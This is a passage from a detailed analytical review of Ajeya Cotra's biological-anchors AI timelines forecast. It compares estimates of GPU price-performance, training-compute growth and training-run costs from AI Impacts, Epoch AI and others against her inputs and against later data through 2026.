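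Including the uncertainty about supply makes the total uncertainty only 6% larger, so using single values makes little difference to Cotra's own distribution. It matters much more to a reader who accepts just one of her hypotheses. If required compute is uncertain by only 1.5 orders of magnitude, adding the uncertainty about supply raises the total to 2.3, an increase of more than half.

A wrong central estimate is a more serious problem than a missing range around it. If hardware improves at the 17-year rate, affordable compute in 2050 is 35 times lower than in Cotra's model, and the whole forecast moves later. Averaging over a range of price trends would correct this only if the range were centred on a better estimate.

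The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If a transformative model requires relatively little compute, systems on the way to it should become impressive and profitable earlier, and investors would then spend more. Spending also affects prices. Lohn and Musser observed that excess demand was already pushing GPUs to two or three times their retail price, so a rapid increase in spending might buy less compute than the forecast implies. Over a longer period, larger orders could lower prices instead. Replacing each value with a separate distribution would miss these connections.

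The forecasting model had no place for uncertainty about supply, which caused a practical difficulty for its users. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn wanted his forecast to allow for wars, pandemics, global economic disruptions and unknown problems, most of which would reduce the money or chips available for training. He included them by changing the weights on the anchors, which describe how much compute an AI model requires, and told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution. He still thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040, but the adjustment raised the probability of later dates.

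Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of the spreadsheet alongside her best guess, and anyone could enter other numbers in the template. Her sensitivity analysis put the earliest plausible median at 2040 and the latest at 2080. These alternatives show how far the date moves when several inputs change together, including the required compute. They do not give the probability of each case, so a reader who wants a single forecast that accounts for uncertainty about prices and spending has to decide how much weight to give each version.

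## What larger datasets found about hardware prices after 2020

In a 2022 study of 470 GPUs for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that single-precision speed per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years between 2006 and 2021. That rate was almost exactly what Cotra had assumed, a doubling every 2.5 years, and much faster than the rate AI Impacts had measured. A 2026 Epoch AI study estimates a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips sold since 2023, but it uses a different measure of performance.

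In this section, price-performance means peak speed per dollar of purchase price. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time is for computation delivered per dollar, which grows at the same rate only if utilization and the working life of chips stay constant.

### The 2022 study of 470 GPUs

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged the Median Group's 223 cards with 413 from a 2019 dataset by Sun and colleagues, then removed duplicates. They dropped all cards from before 2006, because most of these had no published theoretical speed and predated general-purpose computing on GPUs. They also discarded the half-precision speeds of 20 cards, which were about 60 times lower than the same cards' single-precision speeds and looked like errors. Some may have been genuine, since AI Impacts had found similar gaps in double precision, but nobody would buy those cards for half-precision work in either case.

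| GPUs | Number | Doubling time of speed per dollar (years) | 95% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, single precision | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 |
| Used in machine learning, single precision | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 |
| Best value in each month, single precision | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 |
| All with a half-precision speed, half precision | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 |

The machine learning group comes from 75 papers on milestone models, whose developers had used 42 types of GPU, 26 of which had prices in the dataset. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu doubted that these chips had improved faster than others. The older ones were of average value for their time and the newer ones were among the best, so developers may have become more selective. Switching from average cards to the best ones gives a developer more speed per dollar, but only once. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu therefore preferred a doubling time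 of 2.5 years, and considered anything below two years or above three implausible.

They also checked whether cards with a known price were typical. Speed alone doubled every 2.31 years in the priced sample, and the trend was nearly the same across the 1,848 cards with a published speed, priced or not. Missing prices therefore probably did not distort the estimated growth in speed, though this check cannot show whether the unpriced cards became more expensive.

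### Where the figure of 4.4 years came from

Epoch AI quotes AI Impacts' single-precision result as a doubling every 4.4 years, or a factor of ten every 14.7 years. AI Impacts had published two different figures for the factor of ten, 12.5 years at launch prices and 17 years at later selling prices. Their mean is 14.75 years, close to Epoch AI's figure, but averaging does not reproduce the figures Epoch AI quotes for half precision (10.0 years, compared with a mean of 9) or fused multiply-adds (6.1 years, compared with a mean of 4.25).

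A different calculation reproduces all three figures. AI Impacts reported that launch prices per FLOPS fell by 17%, 26% and 46% a year. Treating these rates as yearly *gains* in speed per dollar gives a doubling time of log 2 ÷ log(1 + rate), which for single precision is log 2 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 4.4 years.

| Type of arithmetic | Yearly fall in launch price | Doubling time if treated as a gain | Doubling time Epoch AI quotes | Doubling time from AI Impacts' tenfold times |
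|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 17% | 4.4 years | 4.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Half precision | 26% | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 2.4 years |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 46% | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |

Epoch AI did not explain its conversion, but three exact matches leave little doubt that it mistakenly treated a percentage fall in price as an equal percentage rise in what a dollar buys. If a price falls by 17%, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.83 = 1.20 times as much, a gain of 20%. If it falls by 46%, the gain is 85%.

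For single precision, the error makes AI Impacts' launch-price trend look slower than it was. The disagreement remains after correction, since 3.8 years is still well above 2.46, and selling prices give 5.1. For fused multiply-adds, the disagreement runs in the other direction, and the error makes it look smaller than it is. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu compared their 2.30 years for half precision with 1.8, but the AI Impacts figure was actually 1.2. They distrusted that figure because, by their count, it depended on only nine data points.

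### Why the 2022 study found faster progress

In orders of magnitude per year, the gap between the two studies divides into three nearly equal parts:

| Single-precision trend | Orders of magnitude per year | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 0.122 | |
| Epoch AI, best value in each month | 0.102 | 0.020 |
| AI Impacts, cheapest GPUs at launch prices | 0.080 | 0.022 |
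| AI Impacts, cheapest GPUs at later selling prices | 0.059 | 0.021 |

A third of the gap arises because AI Impacts followed only the cheapest hardware per FLOPS, while Epoch AI fitted a line through every card for its main estimate. That line also rises when poor-value cards catch up with the best ones or disappear from the market, which doesn't benefit a buyer who always chose the best-value card.

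Another third comes from the type of price. Epoch AI uses one price for each card, its launch price, which leaves out later discounts on older cards. Those discounts made AI Impacts' selling prices low in 2011, so their later decline was slow. Such discounts matter little to a developer who buys thousands of the newest data-centre chips, so launch prices are the better guide here.

The remaining third of the difference is between two estimates that both follow the best value and use one price per card. They cover different periods, which probably explains much of it. AI Impacts' series ends in January 2020, during a flat stretch in which no card had beaten the best launch price per FLOPS of 2017. AI Impacts did not conclude that progress had slowed, because it had seen a similar pause between 2009 and 2011. But a fit that ends during a pause will be too shallow if progress then resumes. Epoch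 AI's data start earlier and continue through 2021. AI Impacts left out the steep fall before late 2007 because it suspected that sparse data had caused it. If sparse data had the same effect on Epoch AI's early figures, Epoch AI's line would be too steep.

Inflation may make the difference look smaller than it is. AI Impacts converted its prices to 2019 dollars, but Epoch AI did not say whether it adjusted its prices for inflation. If it did not, correcting for 2% annual inflation would shorten its doubling time from 2.46 years to 2.3.

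The agreement between 2.46 years and Cotra's 2.5 is partly a coincidence. In a passage of her draft that Epoch AI quotes, she put the doubling time from about 2008 to 2018 at three to four years and assumed 2.5 years around 2025, so she was forecasting an acceleration. Her estimate for the earlier period fits AI Impacts' launch prices and is a little slower than Epoch AI's trend for the best cards. According to Epoch AI's trend for all GPUs, hardware had already been improving at about the rate she forecast for 15 years.

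### What single precision leaves out

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a follow-up study, found that single-precision price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 2.9 years, across 33 chips that developers had used for notable AI models between 2010 and 2023. Customers could only rent some of these chips, such as Google's TPUs, so Epoch AI estimated a purchase price from the rental price by assuming that the provider made a 40% profit.

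The follow-up also measured how much speed a single-precision series leaves out. On average, chips with Tensor Cores or similar circuits were about eight times faster in half precision on those circuits than in ordinary single precision. For Nvidia's H100, the ratio was about 15. The number format can also change which card is the best buy. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best single-precision price-performance in the sample, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better per dollar in 4-bit integer arithmetic.

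Suppose a developer moved from single precision to these half-precision circuits over ten years in which single-precision price-performance doubled every 2.1 years. The trend would raise the developer's speed per dollar by about 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the eightfold gain from the switch would add 0.9. Speed per dollar would then double every 1.3 years on average during that decade, and every 2.1 years afterwards.

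Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, looked only at leading data-centre GPUs. Their performance per dollar improved by around 30% a year, which is a doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch AI priced each GPU at an eighth of a complete eight-GPU server, so its estimate is closer to the cost of a training run than any series based on cards alone.

### Performance per dollar since 2023

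Most of these series treat every chip model alike, however few people bought it. For its 2026 study, Epoch AI instead estimated how many of each of 24 AI chips their makers sold in every quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, and calculated:

performance per dollar = combined performance of all chips sold ÷ total spending on them

Each chip is weighted by its share of spending. In constant 2025 dollars, the weighted result grew by 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of its current estimates, gave the same figure in late 2026.

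#### How the measure treats precision

Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones:

990 × 16 = 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second

If a chip doubles its speed only by halving the length of its numbers, it gains nothing on this measure, though a plain count of its operations would double. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* states that the H100 costs six times as much as the P100 of 2016 and performs 17 times as much computation per dollar. Given the P100's half-precision speed, that ratio seems to compare 8-bit operations on the H100 with 16-bit operations on the P100. With 16-bit operations on both, the gain per dollar is about ninefold.

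The measure still counts gains from specialized circuits. It removes the twofold effect of shorter numbers from the V100's eightfold Tensor Core gain, but keeps the fourfold effect of the new circuits.

Developers who switch to shorter number formats get more operations per dollar than the 49% trend indicates. If they moved from 16 bits to 8 over three years, their operations per dollar would double about every 1.1 years during the switch. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains of this kind were over by 2025, which makes its bit-adjusted measure better than a plain count of operations for long-range projections.

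#### One change of generation in twelve quarters

Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Data ending in mid-2024 would have shown a doubling time of about 12 years.

The total gain was also smaller than the fitted rate implies. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that, compared with a dollar spent on H100s at their 2025 price, the average dollar bought 0.92 times as much performance in early 2023 and 2.3 times as much at the end of 2025. Performance per dollar therefore rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, doubling about every two years. The fitted line rises threefold because it starts about a fifth below the first quarter's actual value. At Cotra's rate, performance per dollar would have risen 2.1-fold, so the actual increase was less than a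 fifth larger. Growth had almost stopped again by the last quarter.

Gains in performance per dollar also vary widely from one generation to the next. In early 2023, a dollar spent on the H100 bought 27% more performance than a dollar spent on the A100, which Nvidia had released about two years before. By late 2025, a dollar spent on the GB300 bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the H100. Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling twelve quarters of data, but those quarters cover little more than one change of generation, so resampling them cannot show how the next generation will compare.

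A comparison over a longer period gives some support for doubling times of both 1.7 and 2.5 years. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 offers 37 times the P100's performance per dollar, which is a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years. List prices imply a gain of about four times between the P100 and the V100, mostly from the first Tensor Cores. Excluding that gain, performance per dollar rose ninefold over the remaining eight years, doubling every 2.5 years. This calculation is approximate because it mixes two sources of prices.

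#### Whose price

For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, Epoch AI used estimates of what outside customers paid. For Google and Amazon chips, it used what the companies paid their manufacturing partners, which excludes the profit they make from renting the chips to others. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivered almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. In 2017, AI Impacts had been puzzled by how poor TPUs looked at Google's rental prices. They look much better at Google's own cost, but outside buyers could not get them at that price.

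Most spending went to Nvidia, so the average mainly reflects Nvidia's prices. Epoch AI lowered the price it used for the H100 from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but held the price of every other chip constant, so the trend does not reflect any discounts on those chips.

The figures also leave out servers and electricity. Epoch AI finds that power use per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at similar rates. Including electricity would therefore raise the cost of computation without changing its trend. But if computation per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year while computation per watt doubles only every 2.7 years, power use per dollar of chips will rise by about 15% a year.

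### Comparing the estimates with 2.5 years

The drop from 2.46 years to 1.7 is not evidence that hardware progress accelerated, because the two estimates use different methods. The 2022 estimate gives each model equal weight, includes many gaming cards and leaves out Tensor Cores. The 2026 estimate weights data-centre chips by spending and measures performance on their fastest circuits. Someone could extend the single-precision series to the present, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* charts such a series for machine learning GPUs at launch prices, but single-precision arithmetic matters less and less for training.

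Estimates of speed per chip do not settle the question either, because they ignore price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that single-precision speed doubles every 1.69 years, which is close to the 1.7-year figure. But the price of Nvidia's flagship chip also rose, from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022.

In the table below, "too fast" means Cotra assumed faster progress than the estimate shows. Only the last row is limited to years after her draft, so it is the only direct test of her rate as a forecast.

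| Estimate | Data | Measure per dollar | Doubling time (years) | Cotra's 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest GPUs in two series, up to 2017 | Single-precision peak speed, or benchmark score | 3.0–4.8 | Too fast |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs at launch prices, 2007–2020 | Single-precision peak speed | 3.8 | Too fast |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs at selling prices, 2011–2020 | Single-precision peak speed | 5.1 | Too fast |
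| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs at selling prices, 2015–2020 | Half-precision peak speed | 3.0 | Slightly too fast |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Same, with Tensor Core cards | Half-precision fused multiply-adds | 1.4 | Too slow |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Single-precision peak speed | 2.46 | About right |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 best-value GPUs | Single-precision peak speed | 2.95 | Slightly too fast |
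| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 machine learning GPUs | Single-precision peak speed | 2.07 | Slightly too slow, but within the interval |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 GPUs | Half-precision peak speed | 2.30 | About right |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine learning chips, 2010–2023 | Single-precision peak speed | 2.1 | Slightly too slow, but within the interval |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs | Peak speed, with server costs included | 2.6 | About right |
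| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Peak bit-operations per second | 1.7 | Too slow |

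## What happened to training compute and spending after 2018

Training compute kept growing after 2018, but much more slowly than OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues re-estimated the trend with a larger sample and found a doubling every 5.7 months. From AlexNet to xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, compute doubled about every five months.

### The 2022 re-estimate

Sevilla and colleagues compiled 123 milestone models published between 1952 and early 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI had used. A model normally qualified if its paper advanced the state of the art and was notable in some way, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. They relied on judgement for models from 2020 onwards, which had little time to collect citations. They used OpenAI's two estimation methods and, like OpenAI, generally counted only the final training run.

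They listed three differences from OpenAI's analysis: they included more models, covered later years, and treated "large-scale" models separately. Large-scale models were the unusually expensive projects that began with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. Their results for parts of the data help separate the effects of these three differences.

| Models | Period | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
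|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample | 2012–2017 | 15 | 3.4 | none given |
| All | Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 |
| All except large-scale | Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2–7.8 |
| All | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3–7.1 |
| All | Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.8 |
| All except large-scale | Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 5.0–6.8 |

Using twice as many models from the period OpenAI studied lengthens the doubling time by only 0.3 months. Leaving out the seven large-scale models lengthens it by another 0.8 months. Most of the difference between 3.4 and 5.7 months therefore comes from adding the later years.

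Training compute doubled every 4.5 months between 2017 and 2022. The doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either half because the lines fitted to the two halves do not meet. The first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, and this twentyfold drop makes a single line through all the data flatter. The drop probably reflects a change in the sample, since the first half ends with the very large Go programs and the second contains many more ordinary models.

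Sevilla and colleagues wrote that either including the later years or separating out large-scale models was enough to explain why their result differed from OpenAI's. The table supports the first explanation but only loosely supports the second, because separating out large-scale models brings the doubling time for OpenAI's period to 4.5 months, not 5.7. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since the interval for all models in that period, 2.8 to 6.2 months, includes 5.7.

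#### The AlphaGo systems

The Go programs made growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Among the large-scale models, compute doubled every 3.0 months from the first AlphaGo to AlphaZero, then every 8.7 months until early 2022. Lyzhov's finding that growth had stalled also depended on a Go program. He found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which over the 31 months between them means a doubling every four and a half years.

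Sevilla and colleagues tested this with record-setting models, which used more compute than any model before them. When the two largest Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were included, the records from 2016 to 2022 doubled every 8.5 months according to their table, but every year according to their text. Without the two programs, the records doubled every 7.5 months and fitted a straight line much better. There were also nine record-setters instead of seven, because later models no longer had to exceed AlphaGo Zero's compute.

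They offered several explanations for the apparent slowdown among large-scale models. The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 had pushed the prices of some GPUs in Germany and Austria to three times their list price. Training across thousands of chips was hard to engineer, budgets may have reached a limit, and companies may have kept their largest models secret. They also thought the slowdown might be noise. A lasting limit on budgets is the least convincing of these explanations, since growth at the frontier was rapid after 2020. A simpler explanation is that DeepMind spent an exceptional amount on Go and other developers took several years to catch up.

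Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in the division into two trends. They picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. Other thresholds changed the large-scale doubling time by only about a month.

### Growth since 2020

In its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four- to sixfold growth a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. The trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold. This series contains only language models, so the Go programs cannot distort it.

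Part of the growth comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. It attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer training, though on a logarithmic scale, 1.4-fold annual growth is closer to a fifth of fivefold annual growth. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year.

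A developer's newest flagship model is not always its largest. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 from earlier that year. The trend in training compute for the largest models can continue despite such a drop, but it is of little use for predicting when a particular company will train a larger model.

The estimates become less certain after mid-2025. Epoch AI names Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. If the compute used in the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year from there, the largest run of November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but developers rarely publish enough detail to check this.

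### The old trend and the record

AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017. Grok 4 appeared 93 months later. A doubling every 3.4 months over that time gives:

1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(93 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 2.7 × 10^31 FLOP

If the old trend had continued, a training run in 2025 would have used about 55,000 times Grok 4's compute. At Cotra's projected price for 2025, 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that run would have cost $68 trillion, more than twice US GDP. The old trend would have reached Grok 4's compute in early 2021.

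The projection would have been too high even allowing for the uncertainty in OpenAI's figure. At a doubling time of 6.2 months, the slow end of the interval for OpenAI's period, the largest training run of July 2025 would still have used ten times as much compute as Grok 4. Much of the error came from starting the projection at AlphaGo Zero. Compute doubled 30 times in the 154 months from AlexNet to Grok 4, or once every 5.1 months. AlphaGo Zero used about 90 times as much compute as a model on that trend line, so the doubling time from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 was longer, at eight months.

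Cotra's inputs gave a far more accurate forecast. They implied that a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP would be affordable in 2025, and Grok 4's training used a quarter more than that. They also implied that affordable training compute would double only every five months from 2020.

Carey's trend would have reached the 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP of his simulated childhood 3.4 years after it began, which is early 2021 counting from AlphaGo Zero or late 2021 counting from his post. Grok 4 used 12% less compute than that in mid-2025, about four years later. At fivefold growth a year, developers would have closed the remaining gap in a month. Correcting Carey's multiplication of neuron count by operations per neuron lowers the milestone to 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4 used seven times that.

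Carey was right that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but the trend ended well before developers reached his spending ceilings. Developers could have raised far more money than they chose to spend. GPT-3 was already far below the trend in 2020, when training it cost a few million dollars and Carey's ceiling for a company was $20 billion.

### What the largest runs cost

The cost of training frontier models rose 2.4-fold a year between October 2015 and the end of 2023 (90% interval: 2.0 to 2.9), doubling every nine months, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. The study covers 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they appeared. The cost of each run includes electricity and the value the hardware loses during training. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the most expensive at $40 million. Google's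 Gemini Ultra cost $30 million.

The figures for Google's models are the least certain, because Google does not sell its TPUs. For one TPU generation, the study estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,600 per chip and a price of about $10,700 for a comparable GPU, and used the geometric mean of the two, $5,300. Excluding models trained on TPUs, costs grew about threefold a year.

Epoch AI's dashboard now gives a faster rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year and cost 3.5-fold, computation per dollar grows about 1.43-fold. This is roughly consistent with the 49% annual gain in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured since 2023, although the periods do not match exactly. Cotra had assumed that spending would grow fourfold a year up to 2025 and computation per dollar 1.32-fold, which gives almost the same growth in compute.

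#### An estimate that missed GPT-4

Estimates of the cost of the largest training run depend heavily on which runs are public. In a January 2023 Epoch AI study of 124 models, the most expensive run was that of Minerva, a Google language model, at $3.27 million. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two months later, and the 2024 estimate of its cost was 12 times as high. The two studies calculated hardware costs differently, which may explain some of the gap.

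The January 2023 study also found that the cost of large-scale models had grown by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Extending that trend to the start of 2030 gave a cost of $80 million for a large-scale run, with a 90% interval of $6 million to $700 million. GPT-4 had already cost half of the $80 million. Epoch AI had warned that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero made later models look less extreme. It had also warned that large-scale costs could not grow more slowly than ordinary ones for long, because ordinary models would eventually cost more than large-scale ones.

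Epoch AI's best guess for 2025 was $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. This was much better than the extrapolation because Epoch AI adjusted for likely biases in its cost estimates, partly by intuition.

### Whether a $1 billion run existed by 2025

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. Whether it did depends on how the cost is defined. GPT-4 is an example of how much the figure varies by definition, and the growth rates in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* can be used to project each figure to the end of 2025.

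| What counts as cost | GPT-4 | Extended to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware value used up and electricity, final run only | $40 million | $460 million |
| Renting the chips at public prices, final run only | about $80 million | about $1 billion |
| Experiments, failed attempts and research staff included | about $140–190 million | $1.6–2.2 billion |
| Buying all the hardware | $800 million | about $10 billion |

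The rental figure assumes that GPT-4 would have cost twice as much at public prices, which was the average ratio in the study. The third row starts from the study's estimate of $90 million for all the hardware used up in developing GPT-4. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total development cost of the four models the study examined in detail, and staff made up most of the rest. On these figures, developing GPT-4 cost 3.5 to 4.8 times as much as its final run. This supports the ratio of about five that Cotra's spending ceiling requires.

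At Epoch AI's newer growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, the figure in the first row would reach $1 billion in autumn 2025 and $1.3 billion by the end of that year.

A direct calculation for Grok 4 avoids extrapolating from GPT-4. Suppose xAI trained it on H100s at one-third utilization. The H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, and the study's factors for servers (1.64) and networking (1.23) raise that to about $52,400. Over three years, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, so Grok 4 would have used up the equivalent of 16,000 chips:

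16,000 × $52,400 ≈ $840 million

If the hardware keeps 38% of its value after three years, the cost falls to about $520 million. Electricity would add a few percent, and better utilization would lower the total.

The largest known training run of 2025 therefore probably cost somewhat less than $1 billion, counting only the compute for the final run, which is the definition closest to Cotra's. On this calculation, her forecast was too high by less than a factor of two. Computation was also cheaper than she had assumed, at about 6 to 10 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so Grok 4 could use slightly more compute than her figure at a lower cost.

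If the full purchase price of the hardware is counted, the cost of a model has clearly passed $1 billion. Epoch AI put the hardware for the second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, at nearly $10 billion. Hardware purchases of this size explain why people in the industry spoke of billion-dollar models earlier. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* interprets his figure as an amortized cost, which would put it well above the paper's trend.

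Cost estimates for the same older model can differ widely. Sevilla and colleagues quote an outside estimate of $12 million for AlphaStar, while Cotra had put its final run at about $1 million. Starting from $12 million, spending would have needed to double only every 9.4 months to reach $1 billion in five years.

### What whole companies spend on compute

A company's compute budget covers far more than its largest training run, including experiments, smaller models and serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

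Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing allow a closer look. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives these figures for the first half of each year, with the last row partly estimated:

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
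| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The total rose 3.8-fold in a year, and the part for training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold. Growth then accelerated. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. This implies expenses of about $18.8 billion for the nine months and $9.8 billion for the third quarter, 4.8 times as much as in the same quarter of 2025.

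These accounts also limit what Anthropic could have spent on one model. In the first half of 2025, everything except serving paying customers cost at most $1.31 billion. A $1 billion final run would have left very little for experiments, which usually take most of the money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 newsletter reporting that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute spending. A $1 billion run would have fitted much more easily into the $5.93 billion of early 2026.

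OpenAI was spending more than Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 2.2-fold, from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. Both figures are many times the cost of a single model. A $1 billion training run, for example, would have been less than a tenth of the mid-2025 figure.

#### How the two growth rates are connected

For a few years, single training runs can grow faster than a company's total compute if the company devotes a larger share of it to them. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At one-third utilization, all of that capacity would perform about 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, nearly nine times what Grok 4, the largest known run, used. OpenAI could not devote everything to one run without shutting down its products and research, but the leading companies owned enough compute for a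 run much larger than Grok 4's.

When Epoch AI published the OpenAI figures in 2025, it expected compute growth to slow down soon. It argued that investors would want to see returns before each tenfold increase, and that larger projects take longer to build. It estimated that each tenfold increase adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI thought training runs might still grow fivefold a year for another year or two, as companies gave them a larger share of their compute.

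Growth in spending has not slowed so far. In the latest estimate, OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold of 2024–2025. With chip performance per dollar rising by 49% a year, threefold growth in spending would buy 4.5 times as much compute each year, and fourfold growth would buy 6 times as much. At the threefold rate, single training runs could grow fivefold a year only by taking a slightly larger share of a company's compute each year. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the leading companies cannot keep up their own rates indefinitely unless chip production speeds up.

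### Scoring the tournament

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for compute spending on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* notes that many participants estimated current costs and then applied a modest multiplier. This was reasonable given what they could observe. Even in January 2023, the most expensive run known to Epoch AI had cost $3.27 million, so the superforecasters were allowing for a tenfold increase within two years.

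The forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months later, at an estimated training cost of $40 million, which exceeded their median for the end of 2024. The table below approximates the cost of the largest training run at the end of each forecast year by assuming that costs grew from GPT-4's by 2.4-fold or 3.5-fold a year. The resulting range for 2025 includes most of the range estimated directly for Grok 4.

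| Forecast | Year | Forecast cost | Approximate actual cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2024 | $35 million | $190–380 million | 5 to 11 times too low |
| Epoch AI, January 2023 | 2025 | $380 million | $460 million – $1.3 billion | 1.2 to 3.5 times too low |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | $1 billion | $460 million – $1.3 billion | between 2.2 times too high and 1.3 times too low |
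| Cotra, 2020, conservative case | 2025 | $300 million | $460 million – $1.3 billion | 1.5 to 4.4 times too low |

Cotra's forecast was much closer, although she made it two years earlier and for a later date. She had allowed for unpublished training runs that cost two to eight times as much as published ones. The superforecasters did not mention such runs in their reasoning, although the question covered unreleased models. Multiplying their median by the same factor would have raised it to between $70 million and $280 million. The tournament's experts, few of whom specialized in AI, generally gave answers about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters did.

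In 2022, Cotra became less confident in the forecast and lowered her probability of a $1 billion training run by 2025. Public data at the time supported this change. When the tournament's organizers compared the forecasts in 2023, Epoch AI's cost estimate for the most expensive run was still less than a tenth of her figure, and the organizers could not yet tell which forecast would prove more accurate.

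The superforecasters were further off about growth. Their medians imply that the largest run would cost only about $300 million at the end of 2050. According to the GPT-4 extrapolation, the largest run passed that cost between autumn 2024 and summer 2025.

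## How much these inputs contributed to the report's late forecast

Cotra's best-guess inputs put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050, though later accounts of the draft give 2052 or 2053. In August 2022, she moved her median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can check either median against the outcome. The original forecast looks late because people now expect transformative AI sooner. In his February 2026 review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander described the usual range of current forecasts as the late 2020s to the 2040s.

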